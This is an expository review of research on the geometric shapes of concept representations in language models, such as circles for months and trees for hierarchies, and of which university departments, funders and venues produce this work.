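A circle in a plot of principal components is weak evidence that a network computes with that circle. Gurnee and colleagues explain in an appendix that if the similarity between evenly spaced points depends only on their distance around a cycle, the principal components are sines and cosines. When similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the lowest-frequency waves come first, and the plot shows a circle. Months can therefore form a circle just because they are more similar to their neighbours than to distant months, whether or not any later layer uses the circle. The plot can also hide part of the shape. Engels and colleagues showed flat circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, and Modell and colleagues found that the same points also rise and fall in a third dimension.

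GPT-2 represents days and months in circles but is poor at arithmetic with them. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", covering 49 combinations of starting day and interval, and 144 for months.

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but scores about as well as guessing. The researchers tested whether the circle affects the answer in the two larger models. They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

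The fit proves little, because a linear map from five dimensions has enough freedom to bring almost any seven points fairly close to a circle. Two further results are more convincing. The researchers moved Mistral's activation to points across the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. They also repeated the intervention with the plane that the autoencoder had found in layer 8 without labels. The odds then favoured the new day's answer over the original by about 7 to 1, compared with 13 to 1 for the plane fitted to the task. In layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave odds of 10 to 1, while the plane fitted to layer 8 had no effect.

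Tiblias and colleagues added random noise within the subspaces they had found. Accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. But random subspaces are an easy comparison because they contain little of any feature. A harder test would add noise to a subspace that carries some other property of the same date. Noise also destroys both the information and the shape, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the model relies on the shape.

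When Engels and colleagues replaced the value on the circle and set everything else to its average, the model's answer still followed the circle. The circle is therefore sufficient to determine the answer, though the model might normally use other information as well. Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace for character counts and found that the model became worse at predicting line breaks, so its predictions depend on something in that subspace. To show that the curve itself matters, researchers must find a later step that depends on its shape, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the attention heads that twist one curve onto another.

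## Why training produces these shapes

The circle of months in a language model forms during training. Training starts from random weights, and gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The circle must therefore come from the loss, the text, or the path that gradient descent takes. Researchers have analysed each of these in models far simpler than a language model. Their explanations overlap, and for a concept such as gender they predict much the same geometry.

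### Next-token prediction and gradient descent

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive parallel word differences from the training objective. They model language as a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, and each token corresponds to a different combination of values. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the settled ones.

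The network in this account is a table without layers, with a vector f for each kind of context and a vector g for each token. Softmax combines the two. A concept has a linear representation if changing its value always moves g in the same direction, much as in Park and colleagues' definition.

For a pair such as "king" and "queen", let Δ be the feminine word's vector minus the masculine word's. In a context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of the feminine word are f·Δ, where f is the context vector. Theorem 3 assumes that these log-odds equal the same number b for every pair and every such context. Any two differences then have the same dot product with all these context vectors, so their projections onto the span of those vectors are equal. The assumption holds if gender is independent of all the other concepts, which is unlikely in real text. If both genders are equally likely, b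 is 0, so the shared component is zero and the theorem gives no direction.

The more important result concerns contexts that do settle the concept. In a context about a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing the two scores apart. With f₁ for a female context and f₀ for a male one, Jiang and colleagues reduce this part of the loss to

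exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀).

If the two context vectors f₁ and f₀ are held fixed, the differences for all pairs converge to the same direction (Theorem 4). The two vectors must point in different directions, because otherwise no Δ could separate them.

If f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (0, 1), then with very small steps a difference that starts at (a, b) reaches (ln(t + eᵃ), −ln(t + e⁻ᵇ)) at time t. Two differences that start at (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are perpendicular at first, but by t = 10 they have moved to (2.86, −2.34) and (2.34, −2.32), and their cosine is 0.996. Both keep growing along (1, −1), the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin.

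If gradient descent also trains the context vectors, f₁ − f₀ turns towards the same direction (Theorem 5). The probe and the steering vector for gender would then point the same way under the ordinary dot product. The proof assumes that all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, which is nearly true of random vectors in high dimensions. This alignment could explain why the ordinary dot product worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, even though softmax leaves the angles undetermined. It does not explain why the ordinary dot product showed no sensible pattern in Gemma-2B.

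In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for one concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97, even though the concepts depended on one another in random ways. The strong assumption of Theorem 3 was therefore not necessary. In LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages was closer to related word directions than to unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The theorems about gradient descent cover only the part of the full training problem that involves a single concept.

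### Circles from word counts

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) addresses shapes that yes-or-no concepts do not produce, such as the circle of months. It derives circles and other curves from the statistics of text, starting with word2vec, a 2013 method that learns word vectors only from how often words occur near one another.

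Let r be the number of times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. The method approximately looks for vectors whose dot products equal the entries of a matrix M,

M = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1),

which is close to the logarithm of r. For words that meet twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69.

Given M, we can write down the word vectors without any training. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers v that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. We scale each eigenvector to length one and multiply it by √λ, and its entries then give one coordinate for each word. If the word vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, training keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

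Karkada and colleagues assume translation symmetry, meaning the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so April and May have the same entry as October and November. To see what this implies, suppose there are four seasons and the entries, in arbitrary units, are 4, 2, 0 and 2 for seasons 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps apart.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
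| Winter | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry returning to the front. A matrix of this kind is circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves, because moving a wave around the cycle gives another wave of the same frequency. The eigenvalue for k cycles per year is

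4 + 2cos(πk/2) + 0cos(πk) + 2cos(3πk/2),

which gives 8, 4, 0 and 4 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The eigenvector for 8 is (1, 1, 1, 1). It gives all the seasons the same coordinate, so subtracting the average removes it. The two eigenvalues of 4 belong to (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). After scaling, they place winter at (√2, 0), spring at (0, √2), summer at (−√2, 0) and autumn at (0, −√2), which lie on a circle in calendar order. The two eigenvalues are equal because a step forward counts the same as a step back. Unequal ones would have stretched the circle into an ellipse.

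Twelve months allow more waves. In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them, so slow waves have larger eigenvalues than fast ones. If co-occurrence fell by a factor of e over half a year, the wave with one cycle per year would carry 3.7 times the variance of the wave with two. The first two principal components therefore show a circle, and the next ones add ripples that bend the circle out of its plane.

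Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, again built from waves. The curve twists through several dimensions, but a linear probe can still recover the date by adding the waves up to approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove the corresponding result for cyclic data. In one dimension, their bound on the probe's squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components the probe can use.

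The researchers estimated the rate of decay from word counts and compared the predicted curves with word vectors from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations of Gemma 2 2B. The curves matched well for both months and years. The predictions usually got the overall scale wrong, partly because the simplest version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. The curve of years in the word vectors also had kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so much text about them that those years break the symmetry. In Gemma, years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations because each digit is a separate token, an effect that word counts do not predict.

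### Removing pairs of months

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, removing those sentences should destroy it. To test this, the researchers set every entry of M that pairs two months to zero, the value for unrelated words, and computed new word vectors. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing the sentences, but the researchers edited only the matrix and did not retrain a language model.

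With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues excluded "May" when fitting the axes because it is also a verb. The dot products between months came close to the original entries, although the edited matrix contained only zeros for pairs of months.

Their explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". In the seasons example, we can give each season h helper words like these, which co-occur with the season names and with one another in the same 4, 2, 0, 2 pattern, and then set all the entries between season names to zero. If we keep the three largest eigenvalues, the season names still lie on a circle.

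| Helper words per season | Squared radius, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 25 | 93% |

The largest eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, but the edit changes a fixed number of entries (144 for the months). Keeping only the largest eigenvalues matters because vectors that reproduced the edited matrix exactly would have no circle.

In the Wikipedia data, ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. This supports a more general version of the account, in which the seasonal vocabulary as a whole forms the circle and determines where the month names fall on it.

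### Trees from word counts

The same method applies to hierarchies if distance in a tree replaces distance around a cycle. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) found that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur together more often. On average, the entries of M shrink by about 70 percent with each additional step between words in the tree.

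Suppose the words are "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", and M is 4 for a word with itself, 2 for two different plants or two different animals, and 1 for a plant with an animal. Apart from the constant vector, the eigenvectors of M are then contrasts between branches.

| Eigenvector (flower, tree, bird, fish) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | plants from animals |
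| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | flowers from trees |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 2 | birds from fish |

Nava and Wyart prove the general version for trees in which every node above the lowest level has two children. Swapping the two branches below a node changes no distances, so each eigenvector can be chosen either to be constant within each level or to contrast the two branches below a single node. If co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, the leading contrast for a broad split has an eigenvalue at least as large as the one for a finer split. The principal components should therefore separate plants from animals before birds from fish.

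The researchers tested this prediction on many 15-word trees from WordNet. They kept only candidate words with a single meaning and gave each word one parent. For each k, they measured how much the span of the top k eigenvectors of the actual dot-product matrix overlapped with the predicted span. Both word2vec vectors and the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels did.

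They also repeated the test in which Park and colleagues found that a parent's vector is nearly perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. Vectors computed from the fitted decay alone, with no language model, also gave cosines close to zero. In the four-word example, the two are exactly perpendicular. If the vector for "animal" is the average of the vectors for "bird" and "fish", its dot product with the vector for "bird" is 3 and its squared length is also 3, so animal·(bird − animal) = 0.

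Critics had already used nonsense categories and random vectors to show that such right angles are weak evidence of a hierarchy. The word-count explanation goes further by predicting the order of the splits, which random vectors would not reproduce.

### Exact solutions for the course of learning

None of these results describes how the geometry changes during training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive this exactly for a small class of networks. Their data have two yes-or-no concepts, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They take the vector from square to circle in the network's representation, once for red objects and once for blue, and measure the cosine between the two vectors. A cosine of 1 means that shape has the same direction for both colours.

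Up to noise, the activation for an object with shape s = ±1 and colour c = ±1 is

h = m + sS + cC + scI,

where m is the average activation, S and C are the vectors for shape and colour, and I is their interaction. The shape difference is 2S + 2I for red objects and 2S − 2I for blue ones. If S and I are perpendicular, the cosine is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖I‖²/‖S‖². Only the interaction can make the two differences point in different directions.

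The main solution covers linear networks with two layers of weights, trained to minimize squared error. It assumes that the last layer is always optimal for the current activations and that the data treat the two values of each concept symmetrically. Each component then grows separately. If λ measures the strength of a component in the activations, and x and y its strength in the inputs and targets,

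dλ/dt = 2γxyλ/(1 + γλ)²,

where a larger γ means a weaker penalty on the last layer's weights.

While λ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy. If xy is larger for shape than for the interaction, shape pulls far ahead and the cosine approaches 1. Once λ is large, the equation becomes approximately dλ/dt = 2xy/(γλ), so λ² grows in proportion to xy. The interaction then catches up until ν equals √(ν_x ν_y), where ν_x and ν_y are the same ratio for the inputs and the targets. The final cosine is

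(1 − √(ν_x ν_y))/(1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

For example, if the inputs have a cosine of 0 (ν_x = 1) and the targets have a cosine of 0.8 (ν_y = 1/9), the network's cosine ends at 0.5. In a deeper linear network it ends closer to the targets' cosine, at 0.68 with three hidden layers and 0.76 with nine. If the targets have no interaction, the final cosine is 1.

Networks that start from smaller weights get closer to 1 during training and stay there longer before they fall back. A researcher who stops training early could therefore find an almost perfectly linear concept that further training would have weakened.

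Yang and colleagues extend the theory to networks with one very wide nonlinear layer. They prove that two nonlinearities, a smooth S-shaped function and a family that includes ReLU, never increase a positive cosine and generally reduce it. With ReLU, the outcome also depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. The theory does not cover attention or deep nonlinear networks, but some of its predictions still hold there. In Gemma 4 E2B, they removed the nonlinearity from the block of neurons just before the activations they measured. The cosine rose for all 18 language pairs. Probes generalized at least as well for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

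### Experiments that could separate the explanations

For gender, studying a finished model can hardly show which of these accounts is right. Next-token prediction produces parallel differences in the model of Jiang and colleagues, and word counts produce them in the model of Korchinski and colleagues, who assumed that words have yes-or-no attributes. Both can be right, since a model that predicts text well has to reflect which words occur together. Only the accounts based on word counts explain why months form a circle while kinds of animal form a tree. The two accounts of gradient descent differ on whether the cosine approaches 1 by the end of training or usually stays below it. Saved copies of a model from different stages of training could show whether its cosines rise steadily or peak and then fall.

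Researchers can test the role of the text by changing its statistics and retraining the model. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for numbers. In most language models, the vectors for the tokens 0 to 999 contain waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The researchers trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, then used linear probes to read the last digit from each number's vector. In the table, 0 is chance accuracy and 100 is perfect accuracy. The first five rows and the AdamW row are for transformers, the standard design of language models.

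| Training condition | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random by frequency | about 0 |
| Original text, with AdamW as the training algorithm instead of Muon | 72.1 |
| Original text, word2vec | 29.3 |
| Original text, LSTM (an older type of network) | about 0 |

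The waves were clearly visible in every row. They appear even in a count of how often each number occurs, which involves no model. Fu and colleagues prove that such waves are necessary but not sufficient for reading the last digit with a linear probe. They are not sufficient because the average vectors for numbers ending in 3 and in 4 may differ while the individual vectors scatter so widely that the two groups overlap.

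The score fell as the researchers removed connections between numbers and their surroundings, which supports the account based on text. But the LSTM, with the same text and task as the transformer, failed even to tell odd numbers from even ones. This casts some doubt on the claim by Jiang and colleagues that linear structure does not depend on the type of network. However, their theorems assume vectors that can move freely, and the LSTM seems to have learned little about numbers beyond their frequencies.

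Nobody has yet reported a comparable experiment on the months of the year. One could retrain a language model on text in which no two months appear close together, and then on text in which seasonal words also appear at random times of year. If Karkada and colleagues are right, the circle should remain after the first change but not the second. For other relations, Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 result that linear maps between related words, such as those from countries to capitals, tend to emerge only when the words often occur together in the training data. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines when next-token training produces semantic geometry without help from co-occurrence.

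### Inherited geometry and computation

A circle alone is weak evidence that a model computes with it. GPT-2 has circular representations but does calendar arithmetic poorly. Word2vec is a clearer example, because its vectors for months form a circle but it has no later layers that could use it.

A model may still use a shape it inherited. Fu and colleagues trained two of their models further on addition. The one previously trained on ordinary text improved much faster than the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers, though the two may also have differed in other ways.

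Computation can also produce such shapes without language. The researchers trained new models only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the models read in groups of three. Each group in the answer wraps around to zero after 999. The number vectors developed clear waves, and probes could read the last digit from them almost perfectly. When the sums stayed below 1,000, each number was a single token and nothing wrapped around. The waves then varied from run to run, and the probes did no better than guessing. Waves in a model's number vectors could therefore come from ordinary text or from training on arithmetic.

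In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how far averages can explain what happens between layers. For each attention head, they recorded how much attention one token pays to another on average over a large collection of text. Starting from the input vectors, they applied these averages and the model's weights layer by layer, without running the model on any text. In GPT-2, the predicted average activation of each common token had a cosine above 0.9 with the true average through the middle layers, after subtracting the overall mean. The method also worked well for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3-14B, but less well for two Llama models. The predictions got worse when they replaced average attention with counts of how often words occur within five words of each other.

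Early in training, averages can also replace a model's attention heads. When Adler and colleagues replaced every head with its average in three models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the loss on real text did not change. The replacement began to affect the loss around when models learn to continue patterns from earlier in the same text. In a trained model, the heads that differ most from their averages include those that earlier studies had linked to this ability.

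The word "May" illustrates the difference. Its word vector, which combines its uses as a month and as a verb, lies off the circle formed by the other months. In Gemma 2 2B, its representation also stays off the circle in every layer when the word is the only input. When the word follows "The month of the year is", its representation moves towards its place on the circle over successive layers.

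## Which university departments do this work

Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from a symmetry in word counts, using the kind of analysis a physicist would apply to a crystal. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied the same kind of circle with their own methods. A student who wants to work on the geometry of concepts could apply to several kinds of department.

The table below lists nine papers from 2023 to 2026. The selection starts with work at the University of Chicago and the theory of feature manifolds, then adds papers on word counts, the capacity of activation space, candidate shapes and changes of coordinates. The last row is a paper from algebraic topology, *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It studies a model's capabilities rather than its activations, so it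 is only loosely related to the others.

The table is a partial list that favours papers with theorems and excludes research done entirely inside companies. Where a row gives only a university, the paper names no department. A dash means the funder is unspecified. ICML and ICLR are two of the main machine-learning conferences.

| Paper | Where the authors work | Venue | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
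| Park and colleagues, on word pairs | Chicago: Statistics, Data Science Institute | ICML 2024 | US Office of Naval Research, Open Philanthropy |
| Park and colleagues, on hierarchies | Chicago: Statistics, Data Science Institute, Computer Science | ICLR 2025 | — |
| Modell and colleagues | Mathematics at Imperial College London, Edinburgh and Bristol | Preprint, 2025 | — |
| Karkada and colleagues | UC Berkeley, EPFL (Lausanne), Johns Hopkins, Google DeepMind | ICML 2026 | Simons Foundation, Canada's research council NSERC |
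| Nava and Wyart | Johns Hopkins, EPFL | Preprint, 2026 | Simons Foundation |
| Tiblias and colleagues | Computer Science at TU Darmstadt | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | German federal government, state of Hesse |
| Garg and colleagues | Cornell | Preprint, 2026 | None |
| Yao and colleagues | Chinese University of Hong Kong, one independent researcher | Preprint, 2026 | — |
| Liu and colleagues | Guizhou University: Mathematics and Statistics, Computer Science; Chinese Academy of Sciences: Institute of Automation | Preprint, 2026 | China's National Natural Science Foundation, Guizhou bodies |

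### Who pays for it

The funders of this work have very different missions. The Office of Naval Research funds science for the US Navy. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that also supports AI safety research, and is the only funder in the table known mainly for that kind of philanthropy. The Simons Foundation funds the work through its Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, whose principal investigators include Matthieu Wyart and Yasaman Bahri. Both co-wrote the paper on the circle of months.

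In Darmstadt, some of the funding comes through a national centre for applied cybersecurity and some through a distinguished chair that the state of Hesse funds. A mathematician is more likely to find a grant under physics, defence, cybersecurity or machine learning than under geometry.

Companies also contribute. Dhruva Karkada did part of the work on the circle of months during an internship at Google DeepMind, where Bahri works. Modell and colleagues used an embedding model that OpenAI sells as a service.

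### Are these researchers geometers?

Judged by department, the strongest candidates are Alexander Modell, Patrick Rubin-Delanchy and Nick Whiteley, at Imperial, Edinburgh and Bristol. But British statisticians usually belong to mathematics departments, and Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley are statisticians. In their joint paper, the three treat recovering a curve from noisy points as a statistical problem. They warn that researchers who measure distance through nearest-neighbour links often have to remove false links by hand, and they call for more robust estimates. To measure how strongly cosine similarity depends on distance, they use a correlation coefficient that Sourav Chatterjee published in a statistics journal in 2021.

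Kiho Park, first author of both Chicago papers, also trained as a statistician. Park's *CV* lists a bachelor's degree in statistics and mathematical science from Seoul National University and study at Chicago from 2021. Park has taught mathematical statistics and multivariate analysis there, and was an instructor for the preliminary examination in theoretical statistics in the summers of 2023 and 2024. The paper on hierarchies draws on this training by combining discriminant analysis with a shrunken covariance matrix in its estimates.

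Two of the nine papers come from physics. Wyart, a physicist, co-wrote both, and they use the vocabulary of his field. Karkada and colleagues write about wavevectors, boundary conditions and a quantization condition that determines which waves fit on an open line of years. Nava and Wyart use perturbation theory to argue that small irregularities in word counts mix splits of similar size without destroying the order from broad to fine.

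The third test is the mathematics itself. The next table sorts the papers by the branch that contributes most to each.

| Branch | Papers | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | Park and colleagues on word pairs, Karkada and colleagues, Nava and Wyart, Tiblias and colleagues | inner products, covariance, eigenvectors, multidimensional scaling |
| Convex geometry | Park and colleagues on hierarchies | polytopes, simplices |
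| Combinatorics | Garg and colleagues | rank bounds, graph theory, compressed sensing |
| Metric geometry | Modell and colleagues | metric spaces, lengths of paths |
| Group actions | Yao and colleagues | invariants, dual spaces |
| Algebraic topology | Liu and colleagues | cell complexes, homology |
| Differential geometry | none | |

Linear algebra is the most used branch of mathematics in this work, and much of it is at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. For example, Nava and Wyart use it to prove that broad splits come before fine ones. They describe the words in a tree with Haar wavelets, which contrast the two branches below a node. The matrix for the contrasts in a small subtree is then the upper-left corner of the matrix for a larger subtree. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as that of such a corner, so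 the larger subtree's leading split has at least as much variance.

Modell and colleagues chose metric spaces because they wanted something more flexible than the Euclidean spaces and spheres common in learning theory, but more accessible than Riemannian manifolds with a group structure, which other researchers had used to describe the separate factors behind an image. A metric space needs only a rule for distance, so it can describe a tree as well as a curve. Their proofs are short and use standard results. Their hypothesis about how a network represents a feature is the new part.

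Among the researchers discussed earlier, Park, Nief and colleagues come closest to differential geometry in their work on steering, because their measure of distance changes from one context to the next. Yao and colleagues take an approach similar to Felix Klein's. In 1872 Klein proposed defining a geometry by a group of transformations and the properties they leave unchanged, and Yao and colleagues ask anyone making a claim about a representation to specify both.

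The subject is geometric, but the people who work on it tend not to be geometers. A statistician who knows linear algebra well could follow most of these proofs and would already know much of what the experiments require. Someone trained in differential geometry or topology would have less competition but fewer results to build on.

### What a topologist could add

Topologists can test whether the months form a loop with persistent homology, which starts with a small disk around each point and lets the disks grow. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with ten points near a circle. The disks are separate at first, then join into a ring with a hole, and eventually fill the hole. A hole that lasts over a wide range of radii is evidence for a loop, but one that closes almost at once may be noise.

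For twelve points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring disks centred on these points touch when their radius reaches sin(180°/12), or about 0.26. The hole closes when their radius reaches 1 and they meet at the centre.

| Feature | Points | Hole appears | Hole closes | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 12 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Days of the week | 7 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Seasons | 4 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.29 |

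The evidence weakens as the number of points falls, even though all three sets lie exactly on a circle. The method also doesn't use the labels, so a researcher would have to check the order of the months separately. If the model had placed March between August and September, the hole would appear and close at the same radii.

Liu and colleagues apply these ideas to training. They represent what a model can do at each stage as a space built from points, edges, disks and higher-dimensional cells. Ordinary persistent homology assumes that each space contains the one before it, but a model can lose abilities during further training. Liu and colleagues therefore use zigzag persistence, which allows cells to be removed as well as added. They prove that adding an n-dimensional cell can only create a hole of dimension n or remove one of dimension n − 1. For instance, a new edge (n = 1) either closes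 a loop or joins two separate pieces.

The paper contains no data or code. The researcher decides what each cell stands for, and another choice could give different holes. Liu and colleagues accept this and would call a change in topology a candidate for a new capability only if it passes robustness tests and an independent test of behaviour. They cite two papers from 2026 that apply persistent homology directly to language models' representations. Anthea Monod, a mathematician at Imperial, co-wrote one of them.

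The other papers leave open problems for people with different backgrounds. Modell and colleagues had to guess a distance rule for each feature before testing it, and they do not know how to learn an interpretable rule from the data. They say that even a reasonable first guess is hard to find for emotions. Garg and colleagues want to know how much a layer can store if the features are not stored linearly, or if a two-layer network reads them out. The linear representation hypothesis plays a small role in the theory of language models, which they attribute partly to a lack of precise definitions. Karkada and colleagues want a single framework for yes-or-no attributes, continuous attributes and hierarchies.

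### Conferences and journals

Four of the nine papers have appeared at a conference or in a journal, and the other five are preprints. The following account of where such work appears also covers thirteen of the many other papers on the geometry of representations that the nine cite.

| Outlet | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 3 | hierarchies; circles of days and months; place and time |
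| NeurIPS, another main machine-learning conference | 3 | word analogies; the training of word vectors; a model's beliefs about a hidden process |
| ICML | 2 | word pairs; the circle of months |
| Conference on Language Modeling | 1 | truth directions |
| Computational linguistics conferences | 3 | vector arithmetic; numerical attributes; comparing numbers |
| Meetings on geometry and topology in data science | 2 | persistent homology of representations |
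| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | 1 | candidate shapes for time |
| *Entropy*, a journal | 1 | the arrangement of sparse autoencoder features |
| Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research site | 1 | line breaks |

None of these seventeen papers appeared in a statistics or mathematics journal. Some journal papers could be missing, because machine-learning researchers mostly cite one another and the sample leans towards their work. The pattern is still strong enough to matter to someone in a mathematics or statistics department. Computer science departments treat papers at the leading conferences as major publications, but statistics departments have traditionally looked to journals such as the *Annals of Statistics*. A candidate whose papers are all at ICML therefore needs a hiring committee that knows how selective ICML is. The Chicago papers are evidence that this research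 can be done in a statistics department, but not of how much credit the department gives for each paper.

Only Liu and colleagues present their work in the style of a mathematics journal, with subject classification codes and definitions of machine-learning terms for readers outside the field. Most of the others wrote for machine-learning researchers, who want experiments on real models as well as theorems.

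Geometers and topologists can enter the field through smaller meetings. A workshop on geometry, topology and machine learning and a conference on topology, algebra and geometry in data science both published proceedings in 2026. Since 2022, NeurIPS has hosted a workshop called Symmetry and Geometry in Neural Representations, which also attracts neuroscientists. The overlap with neuroscience makes sense because, as Karkada and colleagues point out, grid cells, which help mammals keep track of their position, fire in patterns that a few overlapping waves can describe. Park and colleagues presented their work on hierarchies at a 2024 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability before it appeared at ICLR.

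Some research questions also come from informal publications. Modell and colleagues cite six items from the Transformer Circuits Thread and four posts on the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Their theory of distance answers a question that Chris Olah and Josh Batson of Anthropic raised outside the journals, in a short note. Olah and Batson suspected that the way a manifold bends to achieve certain distances "may actually be quite deep and important."

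### Who does most of the work

Statisticians wrote three of the nine papers, if we count the British mathematicians, who specialise in statistics. Physicists had a leading role in two. Computer scientists wrote two more, counting the Cornell paper, whose authors include the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. No discipline has a majority, but the selection favours theory.

Computer scientists probably do most of the work in the field as a whole. Almost all of the seventeen published papers appeared in outlets run by and for machine-learning or language researchers. Physicists are more prominent in that list than one might expect because Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is an author of four of them. Researchers trained as geometers do the least work in the field.

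Karkada and colleagues suggest dividing the work by question instead of by department. One research programme would predict how geometry arises from training, and another would work out how the parts of a model use that geometry to produce behaviour. University theorists have done much of the work on the first question. The most complete example of work on the second, the study of how Claude predicts line breaks, came from Anthropic, whose researchers had full access to the model. Tiblias and colleagues, working in a university, tried to do some of both by fitting more than sixty thousand manifolds and testing whether the models relied on them.

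### Students, postdocs and posts

The nine papers include work by early-career researchers in several kinds of positions. Park worked on this research while teaching in a statistics department. Federico Tiblias, first author of the Darmstadt paper, has support from a German graduate school for artificial intelligence and works in a large language-technology group. Daniel Korchinski held a Canadian postdoctoral fellowship while working on word statistics at EPFL. Louie Hong Yao, who co-wrote the paper on group actions, has no institutional affiliation.

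These examples also suggest how a supervisor's field shapes a project. Victor Veitch, the senior author at Chicago, belongs to both the statistics department and the Data Science Institute. The group's first paper draws partly on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen under an intervention. Park and colleagues connect their inner product to research on identifiability in causal models and take their definition of a concept from earlier work on image generators. A doctoral student in a geometry group would probably start from different questions.

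Author lists show who has worked on the subject, but not whether departments intend to hire for it. Job advertisements would be better evidence of that, especially if they list interpretability or the theory of deep learning as a preferred area. A post advertised in "machine learning" or "data science" could be open to people who do this work without giving them priority.

### Computing and open models

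A university researcher can do much of this work with little computing. Garg and colleagues needed none for their proofs. The inner product that Park and colleagues use depends only on the unembedding vectors. For LLaMA-2, these vectors form a table of 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, which takes up roughly 260 megabytes at two bytes per number, and a laptop can compute their covariance.

The word-count experiments are similar in scale. The matrix that Karkada and colleagues used for 25,000 words takes 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Counting the words of Wikipedia takes longer, but a researcher only has to do it once.

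Experiments cost more when they need activations from a large model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card, while one with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes. Tiblias and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they ran their 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models at four bits per weight, which reduces the larger one to about 35 gigabytes. Each weight is then rounded to one of sixteen values, which are scaled separately for each group of weights. That rounding could slightly distort the shapes they were measuring, although they found similar shapes in smaller models.

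Training new models costs far more. The experiments that removed numbers from their usual surroundings required training a new model for each version of the text. A similar test for the circle of months would need several training runs, so a theory group without a computing budget would need a partner.

Nearly all the academic experiments also depend on companies that publish their models' weights, such as Meta with Llama and Google with Gemma. Researchers can't run these experiments on a service that returns only text, and one that returns embeddings, like OpenAI's, gives them a single vector per text and no access to the layers that produced it. Modell and colleagues studied the loop of dates in OpenAI's embeddings, but they had to use GPT-2 and Mistral 7B to examine activations inside a language model.

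## Whether the work leads to jobs in AI safety

A few researchers who studied the geometry of concepts as students now work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. That doesn't show that safety employers look for this training, or that they hired these researchers because of it. Researchers' and employers' web pages show where people went to work, and job advertisements show what employers ask for, but usually only the employer knows why it chose one applicant over another.

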